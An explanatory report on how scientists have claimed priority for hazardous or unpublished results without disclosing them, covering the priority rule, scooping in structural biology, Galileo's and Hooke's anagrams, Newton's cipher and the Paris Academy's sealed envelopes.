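# Claiming scientific priority without disclosing results

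## Why being first normally requires publishing

Scientists usually earn credit for a discovery by publishing it. This works well when sharing the result benefits the world, but causes trouble when the result is dangerous. A virologist who works out how to make a pathogen spread more easily, or an AI researcher who finds a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a widely used model, might decide that the responsible course is to say nothing. But if someone else working on the same question finds the result a year later and publishes it, that person will probably get the credit. The researcher who kept quiet has no paper to show that they found it first, and their word is weak evidence because anyone can claim to have known all along.

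In this report, a hazardous finding is a result whose publication could help someone cause serious harm. Priority means being first to a result, as shown by evidence that others accept. Credit is the recognition and rewards that follow from a result, such as citations, prizes, jobs and reputation. Priority is one reason to give credit, but a researcher can have excellent evidence of priority and still get very little credit.

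For about four centuries, people have looked for ways to establish priority without disclosing the result. They have used anagrams, sealed envelopes deposited with academies, secret patents and cryptography, and there is now a proposal to keep hazardous AI research in sealed repositories. Each of these substitutes for all or part of an ordinary published paper.

### What a published paper does

A paper does five jobs at once:

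1. It dates the result.
2. It names the author.
3. It lets others check the result, because the methods and data are there to examine.
4. It passes on the content, so that others can use it.
5. It attracts recognition, since people cite and reward work they have read.

The biologists Vale and Hyman divide establishing priority into two steps that need not happen together. The first is disclosure, a dated event that makes a finding public. The second is validation, in which other scientists decide whether the finding is right and whether it matters. Validation can take decades. For disclosure, they require the data and their interpretation, enough detail about the methods for others to repeat the work, publication in a venue that people in the field look at, and a permanent time stamp. They would not accept a preprint (a manuscript posted online before peer review) as establishing priority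 if its authors withheld methods needed to replicate the work. A withheld result therefore earns no priority under their standard, however good the evidence of its date.

Vale and Hyman, who wanted biologists to post preprints, argue in part that journals date discoveries poorly. They quote a history of the gene-editing technique CRISPR by the geneticist Eric Lander. Virginijus Siksnys sent a paper to *Cell* on 6 April 2012, and the journal rejected it six days later without outside review. Another journal published it online on 4 September. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, who later won a Nobel Prize for their work on CRISPR, submitted their paper to *Science* on 8 June, and it appeared on 28 June. The publication dates therefore reverse the order of submission. Submission dates don't settle who was first either, because they don't show what a manuscript contained when it first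 arrived, and outsiders can't check because peer review is confidential.

No mechanism for claiming a hidden result can pass on the content while the result stays hidden. Such a mechanism should be judged by which of the other four jobs it still does.

### The priority rule

The classic account of why scientists care about being first is "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957), by the sociologist Robert K. Merton. Galileo, Newton, Hooke, Cavendish and Faraday all fought over priority, and Merton wanted to know why otherwise dignified people did this. He attributed the fights to the institutions of science more than to personalities. Once a discovery is published, anyone may use it, so the scientist can own only "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in the work. Recognition might be a law or a disease named after the discoverer, a Nobel Prize, election to an academy,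 or a place in the history books. A scientist who loses it to a rival feels robbed, and the norms of science give them some reason to feel that way.

The philosopher Michael Strevens stated the norm as a precise rule, which Rubin and Schneider quote in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*. Science rewards achievement, not effort or talent, and only the first discovery of a fact or procedure counts as an achievement. Under this rule, a scientist who independently makes the same discovery a week later, with equal skill, has achieved nothing.

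Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that the priority rule, though it looks harsh and wasteful, spreads researchers sensibly across different approaches to a problem. He starts from the premise that once somebody has solved the problem, society has most of what it wanted, so a second success usually adds little.

A hypothetical example shows how the rule could spread researchers across approaches. Suppose ten researchers all join an approach with a 60 percent chance of working. If they would share the reward equally, each can expect 6 percent of it. One of them considers a neglected rival approach with a 20 percent chance. If the two approaches succeed or fail independently, she can expect 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent, even if she collects only when hers works and the crowded one fails. So she switches, which she would have no reason to do under a scheme that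 rewarded effort. If her leaving barely weakens the old team, the chance that somebody solves the problem rises from 60 to about 68 percent.

The more familiar defence of the rule is that it rewards scientists for sharing. Scientific American explains that economists regard scientific knowledge as a public good, which competitors may freely use once it is disclosed. Its discoverer therefore needs some other reason to disclose it, and priority provides one. Vale and Hyman describe a pact in which the scientist releases the knowledge and the community acknowledges its source.

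Neither defence covers a hazardous finding that is kept secret. If credit is a reward for sharing, a researcher who shares nothing hasn't earned it. Strevens's argument assumes that the first success delivers the benefit and so makes later ones redundant, but an undisclosed result delivers no benefit, so a rival's published version is not redundant. One could reply that withholding a hazardous finding is itself a benefit, and that society should reward that too. This seems right as an argument for amending the rule, but scientists who apply the current rule have no reason to give credit for withholding.

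Usually, individual scientists hear about a result, attach a name to it and repeat that name, and prestige goes to whoever most of them have heard of. Rubin and Schneider therefore object to models like Strevens's, which treat the scientific community as a single body awarding a prize to the winner.

Their examples show that being first does not guarantee credit. James Sakoda developed a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods segregate in his dissertation, some twenty years before Thomas Schelling's version, and published it one issue earlier in the same journal. Schelling then wrote a widely accessible book, and students now learn the "Schelling model". In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deeper deterministic theory could lie beneath quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found the flaw again in 1964, when physicists were receptive,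 and got the credit.

Sakoda and Hermann published dated work under their own names, and anyone could check it, but they lacked readers who connected the results with them. A sealed result has no readers at all. Its author may later prove an earlier date beyond dispute, but will then have to persuade everybody to stop calling the result by someone else's name.

### What being second costs

Economists have often modelled research as a contest in which the winner takes everything. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much researchers lose when someone beats them to a result in structural biology, which studies the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The field suits such a study because a given protein's shape has more or less one right answer, and because the field has an unusual archive, the Protein Data Bank.

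Journals require structural biologists to upload a solved structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. Rivals can't see the data or even that a deposit exists, and the journal's editor and reviewers get only a receipt. The Bank releases the structure when the paper comes out, usually two to six months after the upload, or after a year if no paper appears. Until then it holds a complete, dated, hidden result, so the archive is an unintended test of sealed claims.

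Hill and Stein looked for cases in which two or more teams had deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see another's. The team whose structure was released first won the race, and any other team was "scooped". They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 projects, or about 5 percent of their sample. Because the losing team had already finished and deposited its work, it would probably have been first without the winner.

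In one race to determine the structure of a protein complex, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine did. Irvine caught up and deposited its structure in the Protein Data Bank on 27 March 2013. Leiden deposited its own on 3 April, before it could see Irvine's. The Bank released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

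Across all the races, being scooped reduced the chance of publication by 2.6 percentage points, from 88 percent for winners. Scooped papers appeared in journals whose impact factor (a measure of average citations per article) was 0.19 standard deviations lower, and they were about 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They received 21 percent fewer citations over five years, but still got about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations.

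The races weren't perfectly random, since 28 percent of winners came from top-50 universities, compared with 22 percent of losers. But adjusting for the teams' observable characteristics hardly changed the estimates, so the loss seems to come mainly from finishing second.

Journal editors account for much of the penalty for being scooped. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the citation gap was 16 percent, but it shrank to 4 percent when the comparison was between papers in the same journal. Readers therefore cite a scooped paper almost as often as its rival if it appears in an equally good journal, but getting it into one is difficult. Of the scooped papers that did appear in leading journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the rival's structure came out.

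Reputation also affects how citations are divided. A well-regarded lab that scooped a lesser-known one took 65 percent of the pair's citations, but a lesser-known lab that scooped a well-regarded one took only 46 percent. Scooped scientists also received 20 percent fewer citations to the work they published over the next five years, with a drop of 34 percent for novices and 16 percent for veterans. Over ten years, the effects were smaller and too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

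These figures probably don't carry over well to a researcher withholding a hazardous finding, and they likely understate what she would lose. The losing teams' structures all became public, most of them within months. Papers released within a month of the winner's lost no citations, while a delay of eight months was associated with a loss of about 50 percent. Weaker projects may also be slower, so delay may not explain all of that loss. Still, a researcher who withholds for years is well beyond the range of the data, and the trend suggests a larger loss. Hill and Stein rank the teams by release date because a release is the public event that the field notices, so a team that deposits first in secret can still lose.

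The hidden deposit does help with one problem. Hill and Stein cite an argument by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David that latecomers get little credit because they can't prove they would have succeeded without the first team's paper. A deposit made before the rival's release answers that doubt. The doubt is reasonable, because teams scooped before they had deposited were 8 percentage points more likely to go on to use a technique that takes a known, similar structure as a template, which suggests that some were building on the winner's work. Their citation gap was also seven points wider, at 28 percent. These teams also took 1.4 years longer and often changed the scope of their papers, so the wider gap can't be used to measure the value of having a sealed, dated copy.

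Scientists expect far worse than this. Hill and Stein compared survey answers from 822 structural biologists, about 9 percent of those they contacted, with the archive's records.

| | What scientists expected | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

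Because the response rate was so low, the most anxious people may be over-represented. But a researcher deciding whether to hold back a hazardous finding will act on the loss she expects. If these answers are any guide, she will overestimate that loss and feel more pressure to publish than the actual loss justifies.

The 3 percent figure comes from a field in which solving a structure takes months or years. AI can greatly shorten that time. In the late summer of 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had unpublished results on the equations of fluid flow, and rumours began to circulate. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard on 1 September that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions with prizes of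 $1 million each. It then used a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems. About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, they had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time.

Buckmaster and Alpöge made their announcement 12 hours before OpenAI made its own, Quanta Magazine reported. OpenAI recognised their priority on a related problem, the Euler equations for a fluid without viscosity under an outside force. But Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from the pair's work, and whether their private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a part. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents saw none of the work before it was released, though it could not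 rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

If OpenAI's account is right, no mathematics leaked. The company had heard only a rumour that somebody had succeeded, and although the rumour was inaccurate about which problem had been solved, it was enough to prompt an effort costing millions of dollars. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants public priority for a hazardous finding, because announcing that they have a result could set off the same kind of search, even if they keep every detail secret.

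## Anagrams and ciphers as early claims to a discovery

In the seventeenth century, astronomers and mathematicians often announced a discovery without saying what it was. They wrote the discovery as a short sentence, usually in Latin, scrambled the letters, and sent them to colleagues or printed them in a book. If a rival later announced the same discovery, the author could unscramble the letters and point to the date.

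Cryptographers now call this kind of scheme a commitment. The author publishes a token that fixes a hidden statement, so that others can check the statement when the author reveals it later. *From ciphers to confidentiality* (Biagioli, 2012), a history of priority claims, quotes a modern definition that compares a commitment to a safe. Alice locks a message in the safe, gives the safe to Bob and keeps the key. Later she opens the commitment by giving him the key.

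A scheme for claiming a discovery without disclosing it needs two properties. It must be hiding, meaning that the token the author releases, such as an anagram, does not reveal the statement. It must also be binding, meaning that the author cannot later match the token to a different statement. Anagrams have both properties only to a degree.

### Galileo's two anagrams

In July 1610 Galileo turned his telescope on Saturn and saw what looked like three bodies in a row. Van Helden (1970), in *The Study of Saturn's Rings 1610-1675*, describes how he announced it. He told his patrons, the Medici, in plain words and asked them to keep the secret, so that they would know nobody had seen it before him. To other people, including the astronomer Johannes Kepler in Prague and the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome, he sent this:

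smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras

On 13 November Galileo gave the solution to his anagram, *Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi*, or "I have observed the highest planet to be tri-formed". The "highest planet" was Saturn, the most distant then known.

Kepler had already tried to solve it. Earlier that year he had suggested that Mars might have two moons, and he arranged Galileo's letters into *Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles*, "Hail twin companionship, children of Mars". MathPages' *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars* describes this as one letter away from a perfect anagram. But in the spelling Van Helden gives, and with u and v counted as one letter, as was usual in Latin, Kepler's sentence uses the same 37 letters as Galileo's.

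So hiding held up well against one of the best astronomers in Europe, but binding did not. The same token fitted two different discoveries, and Kepler had found the second without any intention to cheat. If somebody had announced two moons of Mars that autumn, a dishonest Galileo could have produced Kepler's sentence and claimed them. (Mars does have two moons, which Asaph Hall discovered in 1877.)

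Galileo's own sentence was also wrong. He had mistaken Saturn's ring, which his telescope couldn't show clearly, for two companions, and these vanished from view in 1612 because the ring had turned edge-on. The anagram could date his belief to 1610 without showing that it was correct.

Galileo's second anagram looked like an ordinary sentence. On 11 December 1610 he sent *Haec immatura a me iam frustra leguntur o.y.*, which Rutgers' *Galileo Galilei's Anagram* translates as "These are at present too young to be read by me". The o and y were letters he couldn't fit in. Orzel, in *Advent Calendar of Science Stories 10*, credits Kepler with another wrong solution, about a red spot on Jupiter. The solution broke off in the middle of a word. Kepler then begged Galileo for the answer, which came on 1 January 1611: *Cynthiae figuras aemulatur mater amorum*, "The mother of love imitates the shape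 of Cynthia". It means that Venus has phases like the Moon's.

Under the old Earth-centred system, Venus should always have looked like a crescent. If it circled the Sun, it should go from nearly full to half-lit to crescent. According to Rutgers, Galileo had seen the first two stages when he sent the anagram, but the crescent began to emerge only around New Year. He had therefore committed himself to a pattern he had not finished observing. Biagioli points out that if a rival had announced the phases before the crescent appeared, Galileo could have revealed the anagram's meaning and claimed the discovery. If the crescent had never appeared, he could have stayed silent.

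An unscrupulous author could send out several anagrams containing incompatible guesses, then reveal the solution only to the one that turned out right. This would work even if each anagram perfectly concealed its message and could not be given a different solution later. To prevent it, the witnesses would have to keep count of the author's anagrams and ask about any left unexplained.

### Huygens and Wallis

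Christiaan Huygens, the Dutch astronomer who later worked out what Saturn's companions were, used anagrams more systematically. On 25 March 1655 he noticed a small star near Saturn, which was the moon now called Titan. He worked out how long it took to orbit the planet and in June sent colleagues an anagram made up of a line of Ovid, about bringing distant stars closer to our eyes, followed by the 17 letters left over. The hidden sentence gave Titan's period as sixteen days and four hours, according to the Dutch science academy KNAW's *Huygens and Titan, Saturn's moon* (2012).

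Huygens explained the anagram in a letter to the Oxford mathematician John Wallis on 15 March 1656, and added that he had since found that the four hours should be dropped from the orbital period. The modern value is slightly less than sixteen days. He couldn't correct the sentence unnoticed, because its letters would no longer have matched those in the anagram.

Wallis had answered the Titan anagram with one of his own, and Huygens asked what it meant in the same letter that explained his. This was careless, because a dishonest correspondent could then fit his own letters to Huygens's discovery. Van Helden says Wallis's anagram was about an English co-discovery of the same moon, but reports that it "had no solution at all". Wallis admitted to Huygens on 1 January 1659 that it was a hoax. Since the letters encoded no sentence when he sent them, he probably chose their meaning after reading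 Huygens's explanation. If so, the anagram's failure to bind him to one meaning was deliberate, unlike the accidental failure in Kepler's case.

Huygens also had a second secret, the idea that a ring surrounds Saturn. He came up with it between Christmas 1655 and early February 1656, when the ring was edge-on and nobody could see it. In March 1656 he printed the idea as 62 letters in alphabetical order, though he was still not completely sure of it, according to KNAW's *Huygens' discovery of a ring around Saturn* (2012). He had expected Saturn's "handles" to return by the end of April, but they did not reappear until October. He explained the anagram privately in 1658 and published the full theory in 1659. The anagram suited him well because he always meant to publish but wanted time. It gave him three years to test the idea against his own and other people's observations without losing his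 claim to priority.

By the late 1660s the Royal Society of London was discussing how to make such claims more reliable. In 1668 Wallis called for an international standard to stop anyone from giving a cipher a meaning its author hadn't intended. *Scientific Challenges and Encryption of Discoveries in the 17th Century Rational Mechanics*, an essay from the British Society for the History of Mathematics, reports that Huygens had also proposed rules, including a limit of sixty letters.

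The rules did not end doubts about ciphers. In February 1669 the Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, wrote to Huygens asking whether somebody might find another secret that fit the cipher Huygens had just deposited. Oldenburg thought a clever person could do this with one of Christopher Wren's ciphers. The same month, Wallis wrote to Oldenburg, guessing that a coded letter from Huygens concerned a way of turning a hyperbolic solid with ordinary instruments, and suggested letters to match. Huygens still gave the Society anagrams of fourteen propositions to keep later that year, according to the Royal Society's *Discoveries in anagrams*.

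### How hard is an anagram to solve?

In October 1675, during a dispute with Huygens, the English experimenter Robert Hooke printed four anagrams at the end of a book about instruments. The best known is

ceiiinosssttuu

which he explained in 1678 as *ut tensio, sic vis*, "as the extension, so the force". Stretching a spring twice as far takes twice the force, a rule now called Hooke's law.

Fourteen different letters could stand in 14! orders (14 × 13 × 12 and so on down to 1). But swapping one i with another changes nothing, so we must divide by the number of ways to shuffle each set of repeated letters among themselves. Hooke's anagram has i and s three times each and t and u twice each:

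14! / (3! × 3! × 2! × 2!) = 87,178,291,200 / 144 = 605,404,800

Someone who wrote out one arrangement every second would need about 19 years to get through them all.

A sensible solver would instead start from the title Hooke had given the anagram, "The true theory of elasticity or Springness", and try *tensio*, the Latin for stretching. All its letters are in the anagram, and removing them leaves eight, which have only 5,040 arrangements. Removing *vis*, force, then leaves c, i, s, t and u, which have 120 arrangements, and *ut* and *sic* are easy to spot among them. Someone who already suspected that force grows in proportion to stretch could just write the idea in Latin in a few different ways and compare the letter counts.

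The figure of 605 million therefore measures the difficulty for a solver who knows nothing about the subject. The people from whom Hooke most wanted to hide his law were rivals who worked on springs, and they had the best chance of guessing it. (Hashes, the modern form of commitment, have the same weakness when the content is easy to guess.)

A longer anagram is harder to solve, but it is also easier to fit to a second sentence. Galileo's 37 letters have about 1.2 × 10³³ arrangements. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a billion sensible Latin sentences of 30 letters. Any two of them can stand side by side, so there are at least a billion billion sensible texts of 60 letters. The number of possible sets of letters, using the 23-letter Latin alphabet of the time, grows by a factor of less than 4.2 million. On average, then, a set of 60 letters fits over 200 times as many texts as a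 set of 30. Huygens's limit of sixty letters makes sense for this reason, although his own ring anagram had 62.

Another of Hooke's four anagrams, on "all manner of Arches for Building", was of this longer kind. Its 57-letter solution is *Ut pendet continuum flexile, sic stabit contiguum rigidum inversum*. A hanging chain, turned upside down, gives the best shape for a rigid arch. Hooke had told the Royal Society in 1671 that he had solved the problem, but, as the BSHM essay notes, he never published the solution. It appeared in print only after his death in 1703. If an author dies before explaining an anagram, it does little to establish priority unless someone else has the solution.

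### Newton's one-line claim

In 1676 Isaac Newton wrote a letter intended for Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German mathematician who was also developing calculus. Oldenburg forwarded it in May 1677. Newton said that he couldn't explain the foundation of his method yet and preferred to conceal it:

6accdae13eff7i3l9n4o4qrr4s8t12ux

This is a count of the letters in a Latin sentence, with "6a" meaning six a's and "cc" two c's, as Futility Closet (2024) explains. The sentence describes the task of finding the fluxions from any equation that contains fluents, and finding the fluents from the fluxions. A fluent is a quantity that changes over time and a fluxion is its rate of change, so Newton was referring to differentiation and integration, the two basic operations of calculus.

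Futility Closet overstates the evidence when it argues that an accurate count of the letters proved that Newton had established the theorem by then. The count is good evidence that he had the sentence, but the sentence describes what a method would do and leaves out how to do it. Someone who merely hoped to find such a method could have written the same words. The anagram therefore doesn't show that Newton had a method, although he did have one, which he had begun to develop in 1666.

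The anagram did not prevent a dispute either. Leibniz published first, and from 1699 Newton's supporters accused him of taking Newton's unpublished ideas. Historians now generally think the two men worked independently. The anagram could help to show when Newton had his result, but the dispute was largely about where Leibniz had got his. If anything, the anagram helps Leibniz's case, since he could have learned very little from a list of letters. The Irish Times' *Discovering methods to cleverly conceal* suggests that Newton would have had an unanswerable case for being first if he had explained calculus in the letter, because the letter passed through an intermediary. That seems right, though he would also have given his main rival the method.

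Huygens showed in 1690 how a cipher could give stronger evidence that its author had a result. Leibniz had challenged mathematicians to find the curve of a hanging chain. Huygens sent him a cipher containing an equation for constructing the curve, with most words reduced to their first letters, so that anyone who had solved the problem could read it. Leibniz deciphered it immediately and replied that one sign differed from his own result. Both versions turned out to work. Writing down a correct equation without solving the problem is much harder than writing down a sentence like Newton's.

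Huygens kept asking for Leibniz's cipher in return but never got one. He also wanted Leibniz to exchange ciphers with another contestant, Johann Bernoulli, before either man revealed his solution. Otherwise, he warned in March 1691, Leibniz might later suspect that Bernoulli had not found his answer on his own. Huygens had neglected the same precaution with Wallis 35 years earlier.

### Why the practice arose and faded

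Scientists feared not only their rivals but also the people who registered their claims. An editor, referee or patent clerk has to see a claim to record it, and might steal or leak it. Biagioli argues that no system for establishing priority can remove this risk entirely. An anagram reduced it by letting other people witness a claim without learning its content. They didn't need to understand the subject or even agree to take part, because receiving the letter was enough. When Huygens invented a spring-regulated watch in 1675, he sent Oldenburg an anagram on 30 January and didn't describe the device until three weeks later.

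More witnesses made the date more secure, but also gave more people a chance to crack the anagram. Biagioli adds that recipients naturally took an unsolicited cipher as a challenge, a milder form of the trouble the Navier–Stokes rumour caused.

Long before Galileo, the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon also used anagrams to conceal discoveries such as a recipe for gunpowder, according to the BSHM essay. He was not trying to establish priority, and he expected educated readers to work out the meaning. His method kept the recipe only from the uneducated, which is much less protection than a researcher with a hazardous finding would need today.

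Biagioli found no evidence that anyone still used ciphers to claim priority in the eighteenth century. The BSHM essay says the practice continued and cites the mathematician Leonhard Euler. But the cipher it describes, from 1744, concealed a passage of Julius Caesar, and the other ciphers in the same correspondence were mainly military. They are better evidence of an interest in codes than of the continued use of ciphers to register discoveries.

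In 1847 the Scottish physicist David Brewster, quoted by Biagioli, gave two reasons for the decline: many discoveries don't fit into a short string of letters, and one letter too many or too few can ruin the meaning. Newton's count is one t short of his sentence. Jacob Bernoulli, Johann's brother, left a letter out of a cipher he published in 1691 and got others wrong, and even Biagioli's transcription of Hooke's spring anagram is missing a u. Readers generally forgive such slips when they trust the author, but each forgiven slip gives a dishonest author more room to fit the letters to something else. By 1668 the Royal Society had begun to accept sealed notes, in which an author could deposit a full account of a discovery instead of a single sentence.

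## Sealed envelopes kept by an academy

A sealed note could include measurements, drawings and doubts, and its writer needed no skill with Latin. The Academy of Sciences in Paris still accepts such notes, each known as a *pli cacheté*, or sealed envelope. Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, who have both chaired the commission that opens the envelopes, described the history of these envelopes in the magazine Pour la Science (2013).

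The earliest described cases of sealed deposits came from mathematical contests. In 1696 Johann Bernoulli challenged mathematicians to find the path along which an object descends fastest from one point to another under gravity alone. The Marquis de l'Hôpital, a French mathematician, handed the Academy's secretary a sealed packet on 16 March 1697. On 13 April he opened it and read out his solution.

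Johann used a packet himself during a feud with his brother Jacob, who had set a problem about which curve of a given length encloses the largest area. On 1 February 1701 Johann sent the Academy his solutions, with instructions to keep them sealed until Jacob's had appeared, so neither brother could copy from the other. Huygens had wanted the same protection ten years earlier, when he urged Leibniz to exchange ciphers with Johann. Carosella and Buser say that Johann never solved Jacob's problem correctly.

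The regular series of sealed envelopes began in 1735. One of the Academy's main duties at the time was to examine machines. It approved 377 of them between 1666 and 1735, and approval gave each inventor an exclusive right to exploit the invention. Inventors had reason to worry that their designs would be revealed before approval. In the first envelope that the modern commission opened, in 1976, the author began by saying he feared that the workman building his machines would reveal the design.

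### How a deposit works

The Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004) sets out the current rules. The stated purpose is to give discoveries a definite date without publishing them.

1. The author seals the document in an envelope of at most 38 × 25 × 1.5 cm and writes a name and address on it. A title is optional. So is sealing wax, but the Academy refuses adhesive tape.
2. The author sends this inside a second envelope, with a letter asking the Academy to accept it. The secretariat writes the date of acceptance and a serial number on the sealed envelope, in a special register and on a receipt for the author.
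3. The Academy keeps the envelope in its archives. The author can get it back unopened by returning the receipt, and the register then records the withdrawal.
4. Once two years have passed, the author can return the original receipt and ask for an opening. A commission opens the envelope, reads the contents, consults outside experts if it wishes, and tells the author what it has decided. If the author has died, the heirs can ask instead.
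5. After a hundred years the Academy may open the envelope without anyone's request, and may destroy what it thinks fit.

The hundred-year rule is older than the other rules. According to *From ciphers to confidentiality*, the Academy claimed the right in 1860 to open envelopes after a hundred years, but it left many old ones closed until it set up the commission in 1976.

Leaving a sealed envelope with an academy solves two problems with anagrams. The author can't rearrange a ten-page account to mean something else, so it commits them much more firmly to their original claim. The envelope also hides the result better, because a rival has nothing to test a guess against. With Hooke's anagram, anyone who thought they knew his law could check by counting the letters.

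The date also comes from someone other than the author. A dishonest official who wanted to backdate an envelope would have to fit it into the numbered register and forge a matching receipt. The limit of two deposits per author per year makes it somewhat harder for a depositor to seal many incompatible guesses and later open only the right one.

An author who deposits a sealed envelope has to trust the Academy, because someone there could open it early, swap it or lose it. A good seal may show afterwards that the envelope was opened, but by then someone may have read the contents. This matters because the Academy's members were scientists with rivals of their own. Galileo, by contrast, could safely send his anagram to Kepler, the person most likely to make use of the secret.

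Loss is easier to guard against, because depositors can make a second copy. The French engineers' society Ingénieurs et Scientifiques de France runs its own scheme, and its rules require two copies of every deposit and a fee of 150 euros (IESF, 2021). The Academy asks for only one copy, but its record of custody is impressive. Its archives still hold an unopened flask from 1760, even though the revolutionary government abolished the Academy in 1793 and set up a successor two years later.

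The rules on heirs cause a problem when a finding is hazardous. Heirs can ask the Academy to open an envelope but can't withdraw it, because the Academy wants to secure the dead author's priority. If a virologist sealed a dangerous method and died, her family could disclose it, and even have a copy made, but couldn't take it back. If they did nothing, the commission could still read it a century later.

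### Who used the envelopes

Between 1735 and 1983 the Academy received more than 16,000 envelopes, according to Carosella and Buser. It received about 6 a year until 1830 and about 95 a year after that. The rate fell to 74 a year between 1983 and 1991, and to 48 a year over the next two decades.

Among the authors of some 7,000 envelopes deposited between 1760 and 1960, they count about:

- 1,500 engineers
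- 1,400 physicians
- 1,360 professors and researchers
- 800 members of the Academy
- 400 military officers
- 280 artisans

Only a small fraction of depositors ever asked the Academy to open or return an envelope. Carosella and Buser suggest that an envelope mattered only if a rival claimed the result before the depositor published it. Pasteur deposited three envelopes, in 1848 and 1850, and never needed any of them. *From ciphers to confidentiality* compares the sealed note to an insurance policy that its holder hopes never to use. People expected a cipher's author to explain it before long, but they did not expect this of someone who deposited a sealed note. A cipher's author who took too long effectively gave up priority.

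The low number of openings doesn't show whether the system has succeeded or failed, since an envelope that stays sealed gives little evidence of whether it would have supported a claim to priority.

Some depositors had other motives. Guillaume Duchenne, a physician who used electrodes to study how muscles work, sealed his ideas while he was unknown and published them once he had a reputation. Established scientists sealed results they doubted, and usually lost interest in the envelope once later work settled the matter. Others turned to the Academy after a journal rejected their manuscript. In 1885 the physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey deposited a method for training soldiers to shoot at moving targets, because he wanted only the French army to benefit. Of these cases, this is the closest to a researcher withholding a hazardous finding, though the French army couldn't have learned the method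 from a closed envelope either.

Envelopes opened after a hundred years were of almost no use to their authors. In the late nineteenth century, many pharmacists and retired engineers deposited ways of making organic chemicals. When the commission opened these envelopes, it found that many rested on a basic mistake and others described methods that were possible but obsolete. A few described sound processes that someone else had discovered just after the deposit. The Academy's register could prove that these few depositors had been first, but by then the processes had long been common knowledge, and Carosella and Buser question whether anyone but historians would care.

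Julien Pomart, a deputy director in the department that runs the archives, told the newspaper The Connexion that about 50 sealed envelopes still arrive each year. According to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*, archivists open envelopes three times a year and pass anything promising to specialists, who have nearly caught up with the backlog. Almost all the new deposits come from people not affiliated with a university or research institution.

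Since roughly the 1960s the Academy has also received thick manuscripts from authors who ignore or reject established science. These authors usually ask the Academy to open their envelopes after a few years, hoping to win recognition without going through a journal. Carosella and Buser say they never succeed. The Academy amended its rules because of them. A mainstream scientist who produced a sealed envelope today would probably face some suspicion by association.

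### What the envelopes proved

One of the most successful envelopes belonged to the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. In 1772 most chemists believed that burning substances give off something they called phlogiston. In a note dated 1 November, Lavoisier reported that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, and attributed the gain to the large quantity of air they take in. He suspected that metals gain weight on heating for the same reason. He wanted time for more experiments, and the Academy kept the note closed until May 1773.

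About twenty years later, Lavoisier heard people credit the new chemistry to French chemists in general, and he reprinted the note to argue that the theory was his. The note was good evidence because it contained his experiments and reasoning as well as his conclusion. It also showed the limits of what he had known, since he had written about air and not about oxygen, which Joseph Priestley isolated in 1774 and told him about that autumn. The note therefore supports Lavoisier's claim to have explained the gain in weight, but not a claim to have discovered oxygen. Newton's anagram could not have settled a question of that kind because it contained no method to examine.

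Charles Jackson's envelope was much weaker evidence. Jackson, a physician and chemist in Boston, sent it to the Academy in December 1846. It described how breathing ether causes insensibility, which he said had been shown in dental operations. The Academy opened it on 18 January 1847. William Morton, a Boston dentist, claimed the same discovery, and the Academy drew on Jackson's envelope in awarding each man a prize.

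Morton gave ether to a surgical patient at the Massachusetts General Hospital on 16 October 1846, about two months before the Academy registered Jackson's envelope. Pour la Science mistakenly dates the first major operation under ether to October 1849, which would put the envelope well ahead of it. By December 1846, plenty of people in Boston knew that ether worked. Jackson said that he had given Morton the idea, and he may have been right, but his envelope couldn't prove it. A deposit proves only that the author had the text by a certain day, not that the author had it any earlier or that nobody else had it first.

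Pasteur's fourth envelope had the same limit. Since 1865 he had been working on a disease that was killing silkworms in the south of France. On 20 July 1869 he read a new Austrian publication on the disease, and six days later he deposited a point-by-point rebuttal with photographs taken through a microscope. He wrote that he wanted to avoid any debate about priority. The envelope could show how quickly he had answered the Austrians, but not which objections he had thought of before reading their publication. No dispute followed, and the commission opened the envelope in 1988.

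Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville, who invented a machine that drew the vibrations of a voice as a line, described his unfinished research in two sealed envelopes left with the Academy in January and July 1857. When he realised in 1860 that others were working on the problem, he had the Academy open them and published the contents, according to The Connexion. This helped to establish him as the first person to record sound mechanically. His machine couldn't play sound back, but in 2008 American researchers turned one of his tracings from 1860 into an audible snatch of "Au clair de la lune".

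In April 1877 the poet and inventor Charles Cros deposited a sealed description of a way to play back recorded sound. His method was to engrave the wavy line of the recording as a groove, then run a needle along it to shake a membrane and reproduce the sound. As news of Thomas Edison's phonograph began to spread, Cros asked the Academy to open the envelope, and it read his text aloud on 3 December. Within days Edison had a machine that could reproduce speech, and he applied for an American patent before the end of the month.

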